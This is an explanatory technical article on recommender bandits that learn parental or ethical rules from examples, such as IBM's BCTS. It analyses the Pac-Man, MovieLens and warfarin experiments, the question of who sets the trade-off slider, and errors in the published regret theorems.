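The researchers tested the idea on the arcade game Pac-Man. The player earns 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 500 if a ghost catches it. After eating one of two special capsules, it can briefly eat ghosts for 200 points each. The researchers made "do not eat ghosts" the rule, and the system had to infer it from 100 demonstrations. These came from a program trained with a 1,000-point penalty for eating a ghost, and the researchers added random moves 3% of the time to imitate human error.

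The system used the demonstrations to infer a scoring scheme that treated eating a ghost as the worst possible event, and it trained the rule-following policy on that scheme. Over 100 games, this policy averaged 1,269 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game. The reward-driven policy, trained on the ordinary score, averaged 1,676 points. A player could score at most 2,170 points by eating ghosts and 1,370 without eating any.

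To train the bandit, the researchers gave it a weighted sum after each move:

$$\lambda\,(\text{rule reward}) + (1-\lambda)\,(\text{game reward})$$

Each reward includes the estimated value of the resulting position, since a move in Pac-Man affects what can happen later. The weight λ works in the opposite direction to σ, so the rule-following policy chooses every move when λ is 1 and the reward-driven policy does when λ is 0.

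In *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration*, a shorter account of the same work, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2019) report that the player switched abruptly from eating many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or below to eating almost none when it was above 0.22. The switching-point formula partly explains this. On the scale the researchers used, the learned penalty for eating a ghost is about 930 points, and the game reward is 200. For these immediate rewards alone, the formula gives σ* = 930/1,130, or about 0.82, which corresponds to a λ of 0.18. The remaining difference probably comes from the value of later positions, which this rough calculation leaves out.

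For moderate values of λ above the tipping point, the bandit learned to use the reward-driven policy while no ghost was frightened, since the player could not break the rule then. Once the player had eaten a capsule, the bandit switched to the rule-following policy until the ghosts recovered. An observer could see at every moment which policy was in control, and the researchers give this as their reason for combining whole policies. They had considered merging the two rewards before training a single policy, or pooling two sets of demonstrations, but they did not test either against orchestration.

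They also made the bandit's task easier by giving it a context that contained, apart from a constant, only the distance to the nearest frightened ghost, which is exactly the information needed to tell when the rule matters. A film service has no such simple signal, because a forbidden film could be the child's favourite on any visit. Orchestration does have an advantage over BCTS in that the child's liking for a film can't outweigh the rule when the rule-following policy picks the film. But when the reward-driven policy picks, nothing stops it from doing so. Changing λ also means retraining the bandit, so orchestration would not suit a slider that parents adjust as they go.

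Mattei and Rossi later worked on a different way of combining two policies, in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021). The paper shows that a weighted average can fail to favour a compromise. Suppose a policy for reaching a goal chooses three actions with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and a policy for following rules chooses them with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. People often prefer the middle option in such cases. A weighted average always gives that option a probability of 1/3 and gives at least one of the others the same or more, so no choice of weights makes the middle option the most likely.

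BCTS can pass over compromises in a similar way. If the earlier example also included a thriller with a reward of 0.55 and a permission score of 0.5, at least one of the other two films would score higher than the thriller at every σ. As the parent moved the slider, the recommendation would switch directly from the family film to the horror film.

Glazier and colleagues' alternative imitates a psychological model of deliberation. Before each action, the program considers the goal and the rules one at a time, switching between them at random according to their weights, and gradually builds up a preference. In 100 randomly generated grid worlds, this method took shorter routes and broke fewer rules than the weighted average. Its advantage was greatest when the rules had a high weight. But the method was designed to reproduce human trade-offs, and people break rules when the goal matters enough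 to them. A parent may want a stricter recommender.

### Who should hold the slider

Balakrishnan and colleagues are inconsistent about who should set σ. They give the choice to the system designer in one passage and to "the user" in another, and in their demonstration the parent controlled the slider.

The parent is the natural person to set the slider, because they set the rule and know the child. But a parent can't tell from a number between 0 and 1 where the switching point lies, since that depends on the child's tastes, the scale of the rewards and the number of answers given during teaching. The service could help by listing the low-permission films that would win at each slider position. It already has both scores for every film, so it could make the list before the child sees any recommendations.

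The service can more easily keep the scales consistent, and large platforms already set such weights themselves. In the YouTube system that Chang and colleagues describe, the company decides which secondary measures to protect and how far they may fall. However, a service that earns money from viewing time has a reason to favour reward, and it can't know what a particular family objects to.

A child who controlled the slider could cancel the parent's rule by moving it to 1. Adults who set their own limits can also override them, as Mattei pointed out. VentureBeat suggests that these users could ask a friend or relative to set and control the rules, as some technology executives have tried. The person setting the limits would then be different from the person clicking, as on a child's account.

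Services for teenagers tend to divide control among the teenager, the parents and the company, though their settings are simpler than a reward weight. According to Meta's *New Supervision Tools Give Parents Insights Into Their Teen’s Algorithm and More* (2026), teenagers on Instagram can ask for more or less of a topic, and supervising parents can see the topics. Meta sets the content limits that apply whatever the teenager chooses. Bell (2026) reports in *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out* that American teenagers gained the option to leave Instagram's recommendation algorithm altogether in December 2026, under Meta's settlement with state attorneys general. Pinterest gives parents more direct control. Abdullahi (2026), in *Pinterest Gives Parents a Say in How Much AI Content Teens See*, describes a setting for AI-generated material in teenagers' recommendations, introduced with a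 parental passcode.

Rossi and Mattei ask more broadly who decides the ethical boundary of an AI system. What is acceptable in one culture may not be in another, and they want the people affected to have a voice, along with consumer associations and civil society groups. Their question matters more for the defaults a service applies to millions of families, many of whom will never adjust a slider, than for a rule one parent sets for one child.

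Someone also has to decide when a parent's control ends. In January 2026 the child-safety campaigner Melissa McKay published screenshots in which Google told her son, who was almost 13, that he would soon be able to remove parental supervision from his account. McKay objected that this was not Google's decision. Duffy (2026) reports in *YouTube will let parents stop their teens from endlessly scrolling short videos* that Google has since changed its policy to require a parent's approval before a teenager can end supervision.

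## What the film experiment tested and found

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested BCTS at different reward weights, using real film ratings but invented ages and an invented rule. They compared it with a mask that was given the rule in advance. No children or parents took part.

### How the researchers built the test

The ratings came from MovieLens 20M, a public data set from a film recommendation site that the research group GroupLens runs at the University of Minnesota. According to GroupLens (2016), it holds about 20 million ratings of 27,278 films by 138,493 users, made between January 1995 and March 2015. Each user appears only as a number, without an age. The films have titles, genres and users' tags, but no official age ratings. The researchers had to supply the rest themselves:

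1. They kept the 100 users who had rated the most films and the 1,000 films with the most ratings.
2. Many of the resulting 100,000 pairs of user and film had no rating. The researchers filled the gaps by collaborative filtering, which predicts a missing rating from the ratings of people with similar tastes, and rounded the results to half stars.
3. They described each film by ten yes-or-no entries for genre, although the paper names only nine genres. These entries are the context.
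4. They gave each user one of seven age bands, from 12–17 to 65 and over, at random in the proportions of the US census.
5. They drew up a table of the seven age bands against the ten genres, with a 1 for allowed and a 0 for forbidden. One forbidden genre was enough to rule out a film, so a ban on horror for teenagers also covered horror comedies.
6. They set aside 200 films for the teaching phase, in which a program answered the learner's questions by applying the table.
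7. They then ran 50,000 rounds of recommendation on other films, in the same order at every value of σ.

They repeated the experiment five times with a different 200 teaching films each time, a procedure called cross-validation, and averaged the results.

Some of the rewards in the experiment are predictions, because collaborative filtering filled in missing ratings. The paper does not report how many. Collaborative filtering gives people with similar tastes similar ratings, so the simulated viewers were probably more predictable than real ones.

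### Regret and violations at each setting

The table gives the results for the largest training set, 100,000 randomly chosen teaching examples. Regret is the average reward lost per round compared with the ideal policy that ignores the rule.

| System | Average regret | Violations in 50,000 rounds | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0.229 | 0 | 0% |
| BCTS, σ = 0 | 0.277 | 0 | 0% |
| BCTS, σ = 0.25 | 0.222 | 4.6 | 0.01% |
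| BCTS, σ = 0.5 | 0.193 | 212.0 | 0.4% |
| BCTS, σ = 0.75 | 0.181 | 2,416.6 | 4.8% |
| BCTS, σ = 1 | 0.181 | 27,654.2 | 55% |

In the table Balakrishnan and colleagues provide, BCTS averaged 4.6 violations per run at σ = 0.25, or 23 over the five runs, although they write in the text that it made none. The average was zero only at σ = 0.

The paper doesn't explain how the researchers converted star ratings into rewards between 0 and 1. If they divided by five, a regret of 0.2 is one star. Even at σ = 1, where BCTS optimizes only for reward, its regret relative to the ideal policy was almost 0.2. The ideal policy uses every film's rating, whereas BCTS uses only genres and can't distinguish one pure comedy from another, so part of this regret would remain however long it ran.

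Lowering σ from 1 to 0.75 removed 91% of the violations and left regret unchanged. Lowering it further to 0.5 removed 91% of the remaining violations and added 0.012 to regret. Following the rule probably added so little regret because the researchers assigned ages at random, which made age unrelated to taste. On average, users barred from a film were no keener on it than users allowed to watch it.

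The 55% at σ = 1 also suggests that the invented rule's table excluded around half of all pairs of user and film. When age and taste are unrelated, a system that ignores the rule should break it about as often as a random choice would. The estimate is rough because a reward-driven system may favour a few users, whose ages then count heavily.

More teaching helped at low values of σ but not at high ones. At σ = 0.25, violations fell from 258 with 5,000 random examples to 31 with 10,000 and about 5 with 100,000. At σ = 0.5, they fell from 646 to 202 between the two smallest training sets and then stayed between 200 and 266. At σ = 0.75, they never dropped below 1,987. The violations that remain at the two higher settings probably occur because the weighting lets the reward outweigh the permission score even when the system has learned that a choice is forbidden, so a parent would not remove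 them by answering more questions.

The same reasoning casts doubt on Balakrishnan and colleagues' claim that violations grow more slowly than the number of rounds at every σ below 1. This may be true of the early rounds, but it is unlikely to stay true at σ = 0.75. Once the estimates have settled, a film for which a forbidden choice scores highest will lead to a violation nearly every time it comes up.

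### How a learner could beat the mask

At σ = 0.25, BCTS had a regret of 0.222, compared with 0.229 for the mask. Balakrishnan and colleagues single this out as their most interesting result, because the mask applied the exact rule while BCTS had only learned from examples of it, but they do not explain why it happened.

For σ = 0.25, the most likely explanation is chance. The mask uses no teaching examples, so its regret should not depend on how many there are. Yet across the ten sets of runs (five training sizes, each with two ways of choosing examples), its regret varied from 0.207 to 0.229, averaging 0.218. The 0.229 in the comparison is the mask's worst result of the ten. In the other nine, the mask had lower regret than BCTS at σ = 0.25. The paper's tables give averages without any measure of spread, but the σ = 1 column also shows how much the runs differed. BCTS ignores the teaching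 at that setting, yet its violations ranged from about 22,000 to 27,700.

The result at σ = 0.5 is harder to put down to chance. With 50,000 or more random examples, BCTS had lower regret than the mask every time, by between 0.016 and 0.036. Part of the difference could come from breaking the rule, but only a small part. Since rewards run from 0 to 1, replacing a forbidden choice with a permitted one costs at most 1. Replacing all 212 violations in the largest training set would therefore add at most

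$$\frac{212}{50{,}000} \approx 0.004$$

to the average regret, for a total of about 0.197. This is still below every figure for the mask.

A system that never broke the rule could have collected more reward than the mask did. The mask is given the rule but no information about users' tastes, so it has to try permitted options to find out which ones yield reward, and it loses reward while it does so. Balakrishnan and colleagues' description of the mask as collecting as much reward as possible under the constraints therefore can't be quite right.

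BCTS may have needed to explore less. The permission model can only add up genre weights, so it can give a user allowed to watch everything a higher permission score for a comedy than it gives a user barred from horror and thrillers, even though both are allowed to watch it. These differences would steer BCTS towards a smaller group of users, whose tastes it would then learn sooner, whereas the mask treats all permitted users alike. Chance could also have helped BCTS. If the least restricted users happened to give high ratings, the permission score would also have steered BCTS towards higher rewards. Counting how many different users each system chose would help to separate the two explanations.

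### Choosing a viewer for each film

The arms in this experiment are the 100 users. Each round starts with a film, the system picks one user to recommend it to, and that user's rating is the reward. Balakrishnan and colleagues do not discuss how this arrangement affects the results, so what follows is an interpretation of their design.

When a horror film comes up, the system can recommend it to an adult instead of finding another film for a teenager. Suppose a teenager would bring a reward of 0.9 with a permission score of 0, and the permitted adult with the highest reward would bring 0.8 with a permission score of 1. The permission gap is 1 and the reward gap is 0.1, so by the earlier formula the system chooses the adult when σ is below 1/1.1, or about 0.91. At σ = 0.75, the film therefore goes to the adult.

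If the same teenager opens the app at home, the horror film still has a reward of 0.9 and a permission score of 0, but the alternative is now the best permitted film for this teenager, with a reward of, say, 0.4 and a permission score of 1. The system switches to the horror film when σ rises above 1/1.5, or about 0.67, so it recommends the horror film at σ = 0.75. The low violation counts in the experiment may therefore be a poor guide to how a given slider position would work on a child's account. Among 100 users of assorted tastes, there is usually a permitted viewer who likes a film almost as much as the keenest forbidden one, but a teenager who mainly likes horror may have no permitted film they like almost as much as the forbidden ones.

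A system could avoid violations by never recommending anything to a teenager. If the table allowed every genre for one age band, the system could send all 50,000 recommendations to a single user in that band without a violation. The paper doesn't break down its results by age, so a count of zero could mean that teenagers received suitable films or that they received none.

The experiment also included few teenagers. In census proportions, about nine of the 100 users would be aged 12–17, and nobody was younger than 12. The experiment partly measured compliance with rules for other age groups, because the researchers also considered cases such as relatives who don't want older people to see horror.

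### How thoroughly the program taught the rule

The size of the teaching phase also makes the experiment easier than it may seem. With 200 teaching films and 100 users, there are 20,000 possible questions, one for each film-user pair, so 100,000 answers cover each question five times on average. If the learner draws films and users at random, 5,000 answers cover about 22% of the pairs, 50,000 cover 92% and 100,000 cover over 99%. This is again an inference from the design, since Balakrishnan and colleagues report only the number of answers.

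BCTS had to apply what it learned to films outside the teaching set. But the rule depended only on genre, and BCTS saw the same ten genre entries that the researchers had used to write the rule, so a new horror comedy looked identical to one in the teaching set. The experiment therefore shows that BCTS can recover a rule when it already has the right features. It did not test cases where a parent objects to something the genres leave out, such as cruelty.

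The program always gave the same answer to the same question, so repeating a question added no information about the rule. Repetition did make the learner more certain, which narrows the random draws around each permission score. With narrower draws, the choice between equally permitted users depends less on chance and more on expected reward. This may be why regret also fell as the teaching phase grew. At σ = 0.25, it dropped from 0.275 with 5,000 random examples to 0.222 with 100,000, while at σ = 1 it stayed between 0.179 and 0.183.

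### Real teenagers, parents and films

A researcher who wanted real ages could use MovieLens 1M, an older release that TensorFlow's data set catalogue lists as the largest version with demographic data. It has 6,040 users, of whom 222 gave their age as under 18. *Impacts of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children* (Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues, 2025) compared these minors with the users aged 18 to 49. The two groups differed significantly in the share of their ratings that went to each genre, except for adventure, horror and science fiction.

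Assigning ages at random erases such differences, though they are modest on average. On a scale where 0 means identical genre profiles and 1 means no overlap, minors and adults were 0.013 apart. *The Impact of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children* (Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera, 2025), an earlier study of the same users, found no significant difference overall, but used a statistical test less suited to this kind of data. It did find that minors varied more among themselves than adults did. The exception for horror suggests that minors on MovieLens gave horror about the same share of their ratings as adults did. If so, a ban on horror would restrict films that real teenagers watch.

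The minors in MovieLens 1M had rated an average of 123 films each, compared with 174 for the adults. The IBM researchers kept only the 100 most active of 138,493 raters, so they probably selected people who were especially unlike teenagers. Each simulated user also came up an average of 500 times over 50,000 rounds, far more often than a real child would, and BCTS learned each user's tastes separately.

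Standard recommenders share information between users, but they still served minors somewhat worse than adults. With one widely used method, recommendations scored 0.292 for minors and 0.322 for adults on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect. When Ungruh and colleagues trained the method only on minors' ratings, the score for minors fell to 0.197, which suggests that there was too little data from minors to learn from.

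The experiment also treats tastes as fixed, since a user's rating of a film is the same in round 50,000 as in round 1. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes*, tested this kind of assumption on music. They fitted a simulation to the early listening of each of 1,262 people, aged 12 to 25 at the start, and compared it with what that person played over the next four years. The younger listeners moved further from their original tastes, and the 13-year-olds began to do so almost at once, but age made no overall difference in the simulation. Films may be different, and the study had only 42 listeners aged 13, but a recommender for a child would probably have to keep relearning what the child likes.

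MovieLens ratings are also an imperfect substitute for reactions to recommendations. *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens* (2023) reports that about half of the users entered all their ratings within a single day. Nobody watches dozens of films in a day, so many of these ratings must be based on memories of films seen earlier. They differ from a child's decision to finish or abandon a recommended film, which the experiment did not include.

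The teacher was even less realistic than the viewers. A real parent would make occasional mistakes, though these would largely average out over a hundred answers. Two parents might also disagree, and a lasting disagreement would not average out. If one parent always allows thrillers and the other always refuses them, the permission score for thrillers settles near 0.5, which is 0.5 below the score of a fully permitted film. A child who prefers the thriller by 0.6 would then get it at any σ above 0.5/1.1, or about 0.45. Neither parent chose this compromise, and the slider does not show that they disagreed.

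No independent replication of the film experiment seems to have appeared, and later work by overlapping teams used Pac-Man and grid worlds instead. Researchers could run a more demanding version with existing film data. GroupLens includes identifiers that link each film to outside databases, which researchers could use to add official age ratings. MovieLens 20M also comes with a "tag genome", which scores how strongly films show qualities such as being atmospheric or thought-provoking. Researchers could write a rule in terms of these tags, give BCTS only the genres, and count the violations when the features don't match what the parent cares about. They could also make films the arms and give the system one teenager at a time.

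## How much reward a rule costs, and what the theorems guarantee

The cost of a rule is the best reward available without it minus the best reward available among the permitted options. For a child with context $c$,

$$\text{cost}(c) = \max_{k}\, \mu_k \cdot c \;-\; \max_{k \text{ permitted}}\, \mu_k \cdot c$$

The reward lost by following a rule depends on the child, the films and the rule, but not on the program that makes the recommendations. This loss is never negative, because removing options cannot improve the best one available.

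### One rule, two children

Suppose two families on the invented film service both forbid horror. The first child watches only animation, so $c = (1, 0)$, and the weights given earlier produce these rewards:

| Film | Expected reward | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoon | 0.80 | Yes |
| Documentary | 0.50 | Yes |
| Horror film | 0.40 | No |

The rule costs this child nothing, since the favourite is the cartoon. The second child watches only thrillers, so $c = (0, 1)$:

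| Film | Expected reward | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoon | 0.30 | Yes |
| Documentary | 0.30 | Yes |
| Horror film | 1.00 | No |

Here the rule reduces expected reward by 0.70 per visit. Any recommender that follows the second family's rule for 1,000 visits will therefore have an expected regret of at least 700 against an ideal recommender that maximises reward without the rule. Poor choices among the permitted films add to that regret. Better learning can reduce only this additional regret, so researchers who study strict limits usually measure regret against the best permitted option.

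### The warfarin experiment

Balakrishnan and colleagues' film experiment resembled the first child's case because the system could avoid most violations with almost no loss of reward. Their warfarin-dosing experiment was much closer to the second child's case.

Warfarin is hard to dose correctly, and Balakrishnan and colleagues cite over 40,000 emergency room visits a year related to its dosing. In their experiment, each round was a patient described by 39 numbers, including age, sex and the use of interacting drugs. The arms were a low, medium and high dose, and the system earned a reward for choosing the right one. The researchers then gave patients two extra features at random and supposed that warfarin would badly reduce the quality of life of anyone who had both. For those patients, their invented rule allowed only a fourth arm, "no dose".

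The table shows results for 20,000 patients after 50,000 teaching examples, averaged over five runs. Like the film experiment, this one compared random teaching examples with examples chosen by Thompson sampling.

| System | Regret per patient (random examples) | Violations per 1,000 (random examples) | Regret per patient (Thompson sampling) | Violations per 1,000 (Thompson sampling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
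| Mask | 0.527 | 0 | 0.528 | 0 |
| BCTS, σ = 0 | 0.732 | 7 | 0.759 | 5 |
| BCTS, σ = 0.25 | 0.523 | 9 | 0.522 | 135 |
| BCTS, σ = 0.5 | 0.393 | 209 | 0.380 | 247 |
| BCTS, σ = 0.75 | 0.368 | 249 | 0.368 | 252 |
| BCTS, σ = 1 | 0.370 | 256 | 0.368 | 257 |

At σ = 1, the system broke the rule for about a quarter of all patients. If each of the two features occurred independently in half of patients, a quarter would have both, so the system probably gave warfarin to nearly everyone who should not have had it.

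If a correct dose earned 1 and anything else earned 0, we can work out from these figures how much the rule reduces reward. A doctor who always knew the right dose but had to obey the rule would lose 1 on each of those patients, or about 0.26 per patient overall. BCTS at σ = 1 was right only about 63% of the time, so obeying the rule should have reduced its reward by 0.26 × 0.63, or about 0.16 per patient. This matches the gap between the mask and BCTS at σ = 1.

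With random examples, raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 added 130 units of reward and 200 violations per 1,000 patients, or 0.65 units of reward per violation. This is roughly the chance of getting a dose right, so nearly all the extra reward came from treating patients whom the rule excluded. Balakrishnan and colleagues also conclude that the system could collect more reward only by violating the constraint.

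The paper's text gives about 75 violations per 1,000 at σ = 0.25 with 50,000 examples. The results table lists 135 for that case and 74 for the case with only 5,000 examples, so the text seems to quote the wrong row. The text also gives nearly 20,000 mistakes for the other settings, but the table lists about 5,000 at the higher values of σ and fewer than 200 at σ = 0. Random teaching reduced violations at σ = 0.25 to 9 per 1,000, with slightly less regret than the mask, which is a better result for BCTS than the one in the text.

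When Thompson sampling chose the examples, more teaching eventually increased violations. At σ = 0.25, violations per 1,000 fell from 74 with 5,000 examples to 38 with 10,000, then rose to 236 with 100,000. The paper doesn't explain this, but a learner that seeks approval could easily produce it. Once it learns that the teacher refuses doses for patients with both features, it proposes "no dose" for them and proposes doses mainly for patients who are allowed them. Its record for each dose then consists almost entirely of approvals. The weighted sum fitted to that record gives a dose a high permission score even for a patient with both features, only slightly below the score for "no dose". That small gap is enough at σ = 0, where violations stayed low, but at σ = 0.25 a reward advantage of 0.63 outweighs any permission gap below 0.21.

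### Why a random rule can be cheap or expensive

Balakrishnan and colleagues described the warfarin rule as orthogonal, or unrelated, to reward in their preprint, but as overlapping with reward, not orthogonal to it, in the AAAI version. Both descriptions are partly true. The extra features were random, so they had nothing to do with which dose a patient needed. But for every patient the rule affected, it removed all the options that could earn a reward.

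Ages in the film experiment were also random, and its rule excluded about half of all film-user pairs. Yet in the runs matching the right-hand columns above, the mask's average regret was 0.220 against 0.182 at σ = 1, a gap of only 0.04. The reward scales of the film and warfarin experiments may not be comparable. The film rule had less effect because a film barred to half the users still had about 50 possible viewers, whereas a patient barred from warfarin had only one option, which earned nothing.

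A simple model shows how much the number of options matters. If the rewards of $n$ options are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of them averages $n/(n+1)$. When a rule removes options at random and leaves $m$, its average cost is

$$\frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{m}{m+1}$$

Removing two of four options lowers the reward by 0.13, and removing 50 of 100 lowers it by 0.01. A streaming catalogue has thousands of films, so a rule unrelated to a child's taste would lower the reward very little. A parent's rule, however, removes whole kinds of film rather than a random selection, so the loss depends on whether it removes the child's favourites.

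### Do people prefer the films that carry warnings?

Some evidence on this comes from ratings by ordinary film viewers. Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*, joined a later, larger MovieLens release to data from Does the Dog Die?, a website where volunteers vote on whether a film contains things that some viewers want to avoid. The combined dataset covers 32,604 films, 22.9 million ratings and 137 warnings, from the death of an animal to flashing lights. A film counts as having a warning if at least 75% of the votes on that warning are "yes".

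For seven of the ten most common warnings, films with the warning had lower average ratings than films without it. The difference was −0.15 stars for both blood or gore and kidnapping, −0.08 for gun violence and −0.06 for sexual content. Films with alcohol abuse were rated slightly higher (+0.06), as were films with sad endings (+0.05). These differences are small on a five-star scale, and they give no sign that the material parents worry about makes films popular.

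These averages come from general users, not minors, and those users chose what to watch. People who hate gore seldom watch gory films, so the ratings of those films come disproportionately from people who can tolerate gore.

Even a perfectly representative average rating would not show how much a rule reduces reward. Suppose that 90 children in 100 rate horror 0.1 below everything else and the other ten rate it 0.8 above. The average rating of horror is then 0.01 lower than that of other films, but banning it still lowers the average reward by 0.08, because the ten lose 0.8 each and the other 90 lose nothing.

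Kovacs and colleagues also tested whether recommenders increase people's exposure to warnings. For each of 1,000 users, they divided the share of the top 100 recommendations that carried a warning by the share among films the user had liked, then subtracted 1. If 20% of the films a user liked have a gore warning and 15% of the recommendations do, the result is −25%. A personalised collaborative filtering method recommended a smaller share of films with warnings than users had among the films they liked. Recommending the films with the highest average ratings to everyone produced the most warnings.

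This is mildly reassuring, but the personalised method was not strong. Only about one in 480 of its top-ten recommendations was a film the user had rated highly in the held-out data, although users may have liked others they never rated. A recommender that was better at finding what people like might recommend more horror to a horror fan. Labels were also sparse, with no votes on 79% of film-warning pairs. If the calculation treated those films as free of the warning, a recommender that favoured obscure films would have looked milder than it was.

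For most children, a content rule on a large film service probably reduces reward only a little, because plenty of films they would enjoy remain. For a teenager who mainly wants horror, the loss may be closer to that under the warfarin rule. No study of real minors seems to have measured how many fall into each group.

### Theorem 1: regret against the reward-only ideal

Balakrishnan and colleagues state two theorems about BCTS in the AAAI paper, without printing proofs. The first compares the system with the ideal that always picks the most rewarding option and takes no account of the rule. With probability $1-\gamma$, it puts the total regret over $T$ rounds at no more than

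$$\underbrace{\sigma\,\frac{d\gamma}{z}\,\sqrt{T^{z+1}}\,(\ln(T)\,d)\,\ln\frac{1}{\gamma}}_{\text{learning term}} \;+\; \underbrace{(1-\sigma)\,c_{\max}\,T\,\lVert \tilde\mu^{*}_{\max} + \mu^{e}_{\min} \rVert_2}_{\text{rule term}}$$

The learning term covers the reward lost while the system finds out what users like. Here $d$ is the number of values in the context, and $z$ is an algorithm parameter between 0 and 1. The term grows more slowly than the number of rounds, $T$. At $z = 0.5$, ignoring the logarithm, 100 times as many rounds produce about 32 times as much regret, so the average regret per round falls by about two thirds. Agrawal and Goyal proved a stronger result for ordinary Thompson sampling. Its regret grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$, so 100 times as many rounds produce only about ten times as much regret.

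The factor $\gamma$ multiplying the learning term is almost certainly a misprint. A guarantee with more certainty has to allow more regret, but as printed, the term shrinks to about 1/20 of its size when certainty rises from 95% to 99.9%. In Agrawal and Goyal's bound, the same change raises the permitted regret over 50,000 rounds by about 18%.

The formula also omits the number of arms, $K$. Agrawal and Goyal could leave $K$ out of one form of their bound because all their arms share a single set of weights, so trying one arm gives information about the others. In BCTS every arm has its own weights. If a service treats each film as an arm, recommending one film gives it no information about the others, so its regret has to grow with the size of the catalogue.

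The rule term covers the reward lost by following the permission scores. Whenever σ is below 1, this term grows in proportion to the number of rounds, $T$, because learning cannot recover the reward lost by obeying a rule. The average regret therefore need not shrink towards zero, however long the system runs.

The size of the rule term is less convincing. Balakrishnan and colleagues explain that the theorem reduces to the bound for ordinary Thompson sampling if the permission weights $\mu^e$ are close to the best reward weights $\tilde\mu^*$. That requires the rule term to vanish when the two are equal, but the formula adds them. If both are (0.8, 0.3), their sum is (1.6, 0.6), which has length 1.71. With $c_{\max}$ = 1 and σ = 0.25, the theorem then allows a loss of 1.28 per round, although no system can lose more than 1 when rewards run from 0 to 1. The printed term vanishes when the two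 sets of weights are exact opposites, which is the worst case for a rule.

A minus sign was probably intended, but changing the sign does not fully fix the formula. The paper defines $\tilde\mu^*_{\max}$ as the largest total size of any arm's weights, which is a single number rather than a list of weights. It defines $\mu^e_{\max}$ the same way, but never defines $\mu^e_{\min}$, which it also uses. Reward weights of (0.8, 0.3) and permission weights of (0.3, 0.8) have the same total size, so subtracting the sizes would give zero even though the two sets favour different films.

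The preprint has the same formula, including the plus sign. The bound is worth comparing with the one in the thirteen-page journal article, *Using multi-armed bandits to learn ethical priorities for online AI systems* (Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2019), before anyone relies on it.

The theorem's wording describes σ as a "distance threshold", which makes no sense for a weight in a sum. The phrase may be left over from an earlier algorithm. In IBM's patent application, Balakrishnan and colleagues describe a system where σ is a distance threshold. Before each choice, the system measures the distance between the reward estimates and the permission estimates of all the options. It follows the permissions if that distance is above σ and the reward if it is below.

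A sound version of the rule term is not hard to derive for BCTS once its estimates have settled. Suppose the system offers film $k$ when the child's favourite is film $k^*$. It does so only if $k$'s lead in permission, weighted by $1-\sigma$, at least makes up for its deficit in reward, weighted by σ. Rearranging that condition gives

$$\text{loss per round} \;\le\; 2\,(1-\sigma)\,\max_k \left|\, \mu_k \cdot c - \mu^e_k \cdot c \,\right|$$

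The right-hand side is zero when every film's permission score equals its reward, consistent with the paper's explanation. In the earlier example, the horror film has a reward of 0.9 and a permission score of 0.1, so its mismatch is 0.8. The family film's mismatch is 0.6. At σ = 0.5 the bound is 0.8, but the system loses only 0.6 in reward by offering the family film.

Even this version is a poor guide to how much reward a rule loses. Suppose a child may watch everything, so all three films on the service have a permission score of 1, and their rewards are 0.55, 0.40 and 0.70. BCTS will pick the film with a reward of 0.70 and lose nothing. The bound at σ = 0.5 still allows a loss of 0.6 per visit, because the documentary's reward is 0.6 below its permission score. The actual loss depends on whether the favourite film is forbidden, which a distance between two sets of weights does not measure.

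### Theorem 2: regret against a blended ideal

The second theorem changes the ideal. The new one knows the true reward weights and the true permission weights, and always picks the option with the highest blend of the two, using a weight of its own, $\sigma^*$. (This is not the switching point, for which the same symbol served earlier.) Let $L(n)$ stand for the learning term of Theorem 1 without its factor σ and with $n$ in place of $T$. The new bound then has two parts:

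$$\max(\sigma^*, \sigma)\,L(T) \;+\; \max(1-\sigma^*,\, 1-\sigma)\,L(N)$$

The theorem's bound has one term for learning rewards over $T$ recommendations and another for learning permissions over $N$ teaching examples. Neither term grows in proportion to $T$, which Balakrishnan and colleagues present as the theorem's main advantage.

The ideal may break the rule. In the earlier example, with $\sigma^* = 0.75$, it offers the forbidden horror film on every visit. A system that did the same for 1,000 visits would break the rule 1,000 times and still have zero regret relative to this ideal.

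As printed, the theorem also cannot be true for every pair of weights. Suppose the ideal uses a weight of 0.75, the system uses 0.5, and the system has learned everything perfectly. The ideal offers the horror film, with a reward of 0.9, and the system offers the family film, with a reward of 0.3. The system's regret is 0.6 on every visit, so its total regret grows in proportion to $T$. If the weights are swapped, the regret is −0.6 per visit, and the system appears to beat the ideal by breaking the rule.

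Even with the two weights matched, the theorem fails if the number of teaching examples is fixed. The permission model stops learning when the parent leaves, so its remaining uncertainty affects every later round. Suppose two permitted films have rewards of 0.9 and 0.3, and the teaching phase was short. The random draws around their permission scores will put the worse film ahead in a fixed share of visits. If that share is 1%, the regret is 0.006 per visit, or 6 after 1,000 visits and 600 after 100,000. The teaching part of the bound also grows as the parent answers more questions. That would be right for approvals missed during teaching, but those harm nobody, and more answers should reduce later mistakes.

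### No bound on violations

Neither theorem bounds the violation count $E(T)$. Balakrishnan and colleagues say they are interested in it but study it only by experiment. Theorem 1 is most favourable at σ = 1, where the rule term vanishes and the parent's answers have no effect.

A modest guarantee does follow from the scoring rule. Suppose the estimates have settled, and in every context each forbidden film's permission score is at least $g$ below that of some permitted film. Since rewards run from 0 to 1, a forbidden film's reward advantage is at most 1, so it can never win when

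$$\sigma < \frac{g}{1+g}$$

The limit is 0.5 for a gap of 1, 0.44 for a gap of 0.8, and 0.25 for the horror comedy whose learned gap was only a third. A service could calculate $g$ from the permission scores before the child's first visit and stop the slider at the limit. The random draws would still cause an occasional violation unless the service switched them off for permissions. The guarantee would also cover only the rule the system had learned, so a film the parent had approved by mistake would count as permitted.

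## Limits that every recommendation must meet

A mask removes forbidden films before the bandit chooses, so the bandit cannot recommend one however much a child likes it. If a parent bans horror, the service uses Thompson sampling to explore only the cartoon and the documentary. The child finishes the cartoon 55% of the time and the documentary 40% of the time, so the bandit soon settles on the cartoon, and its regret against the best permitted film almost stops growing.

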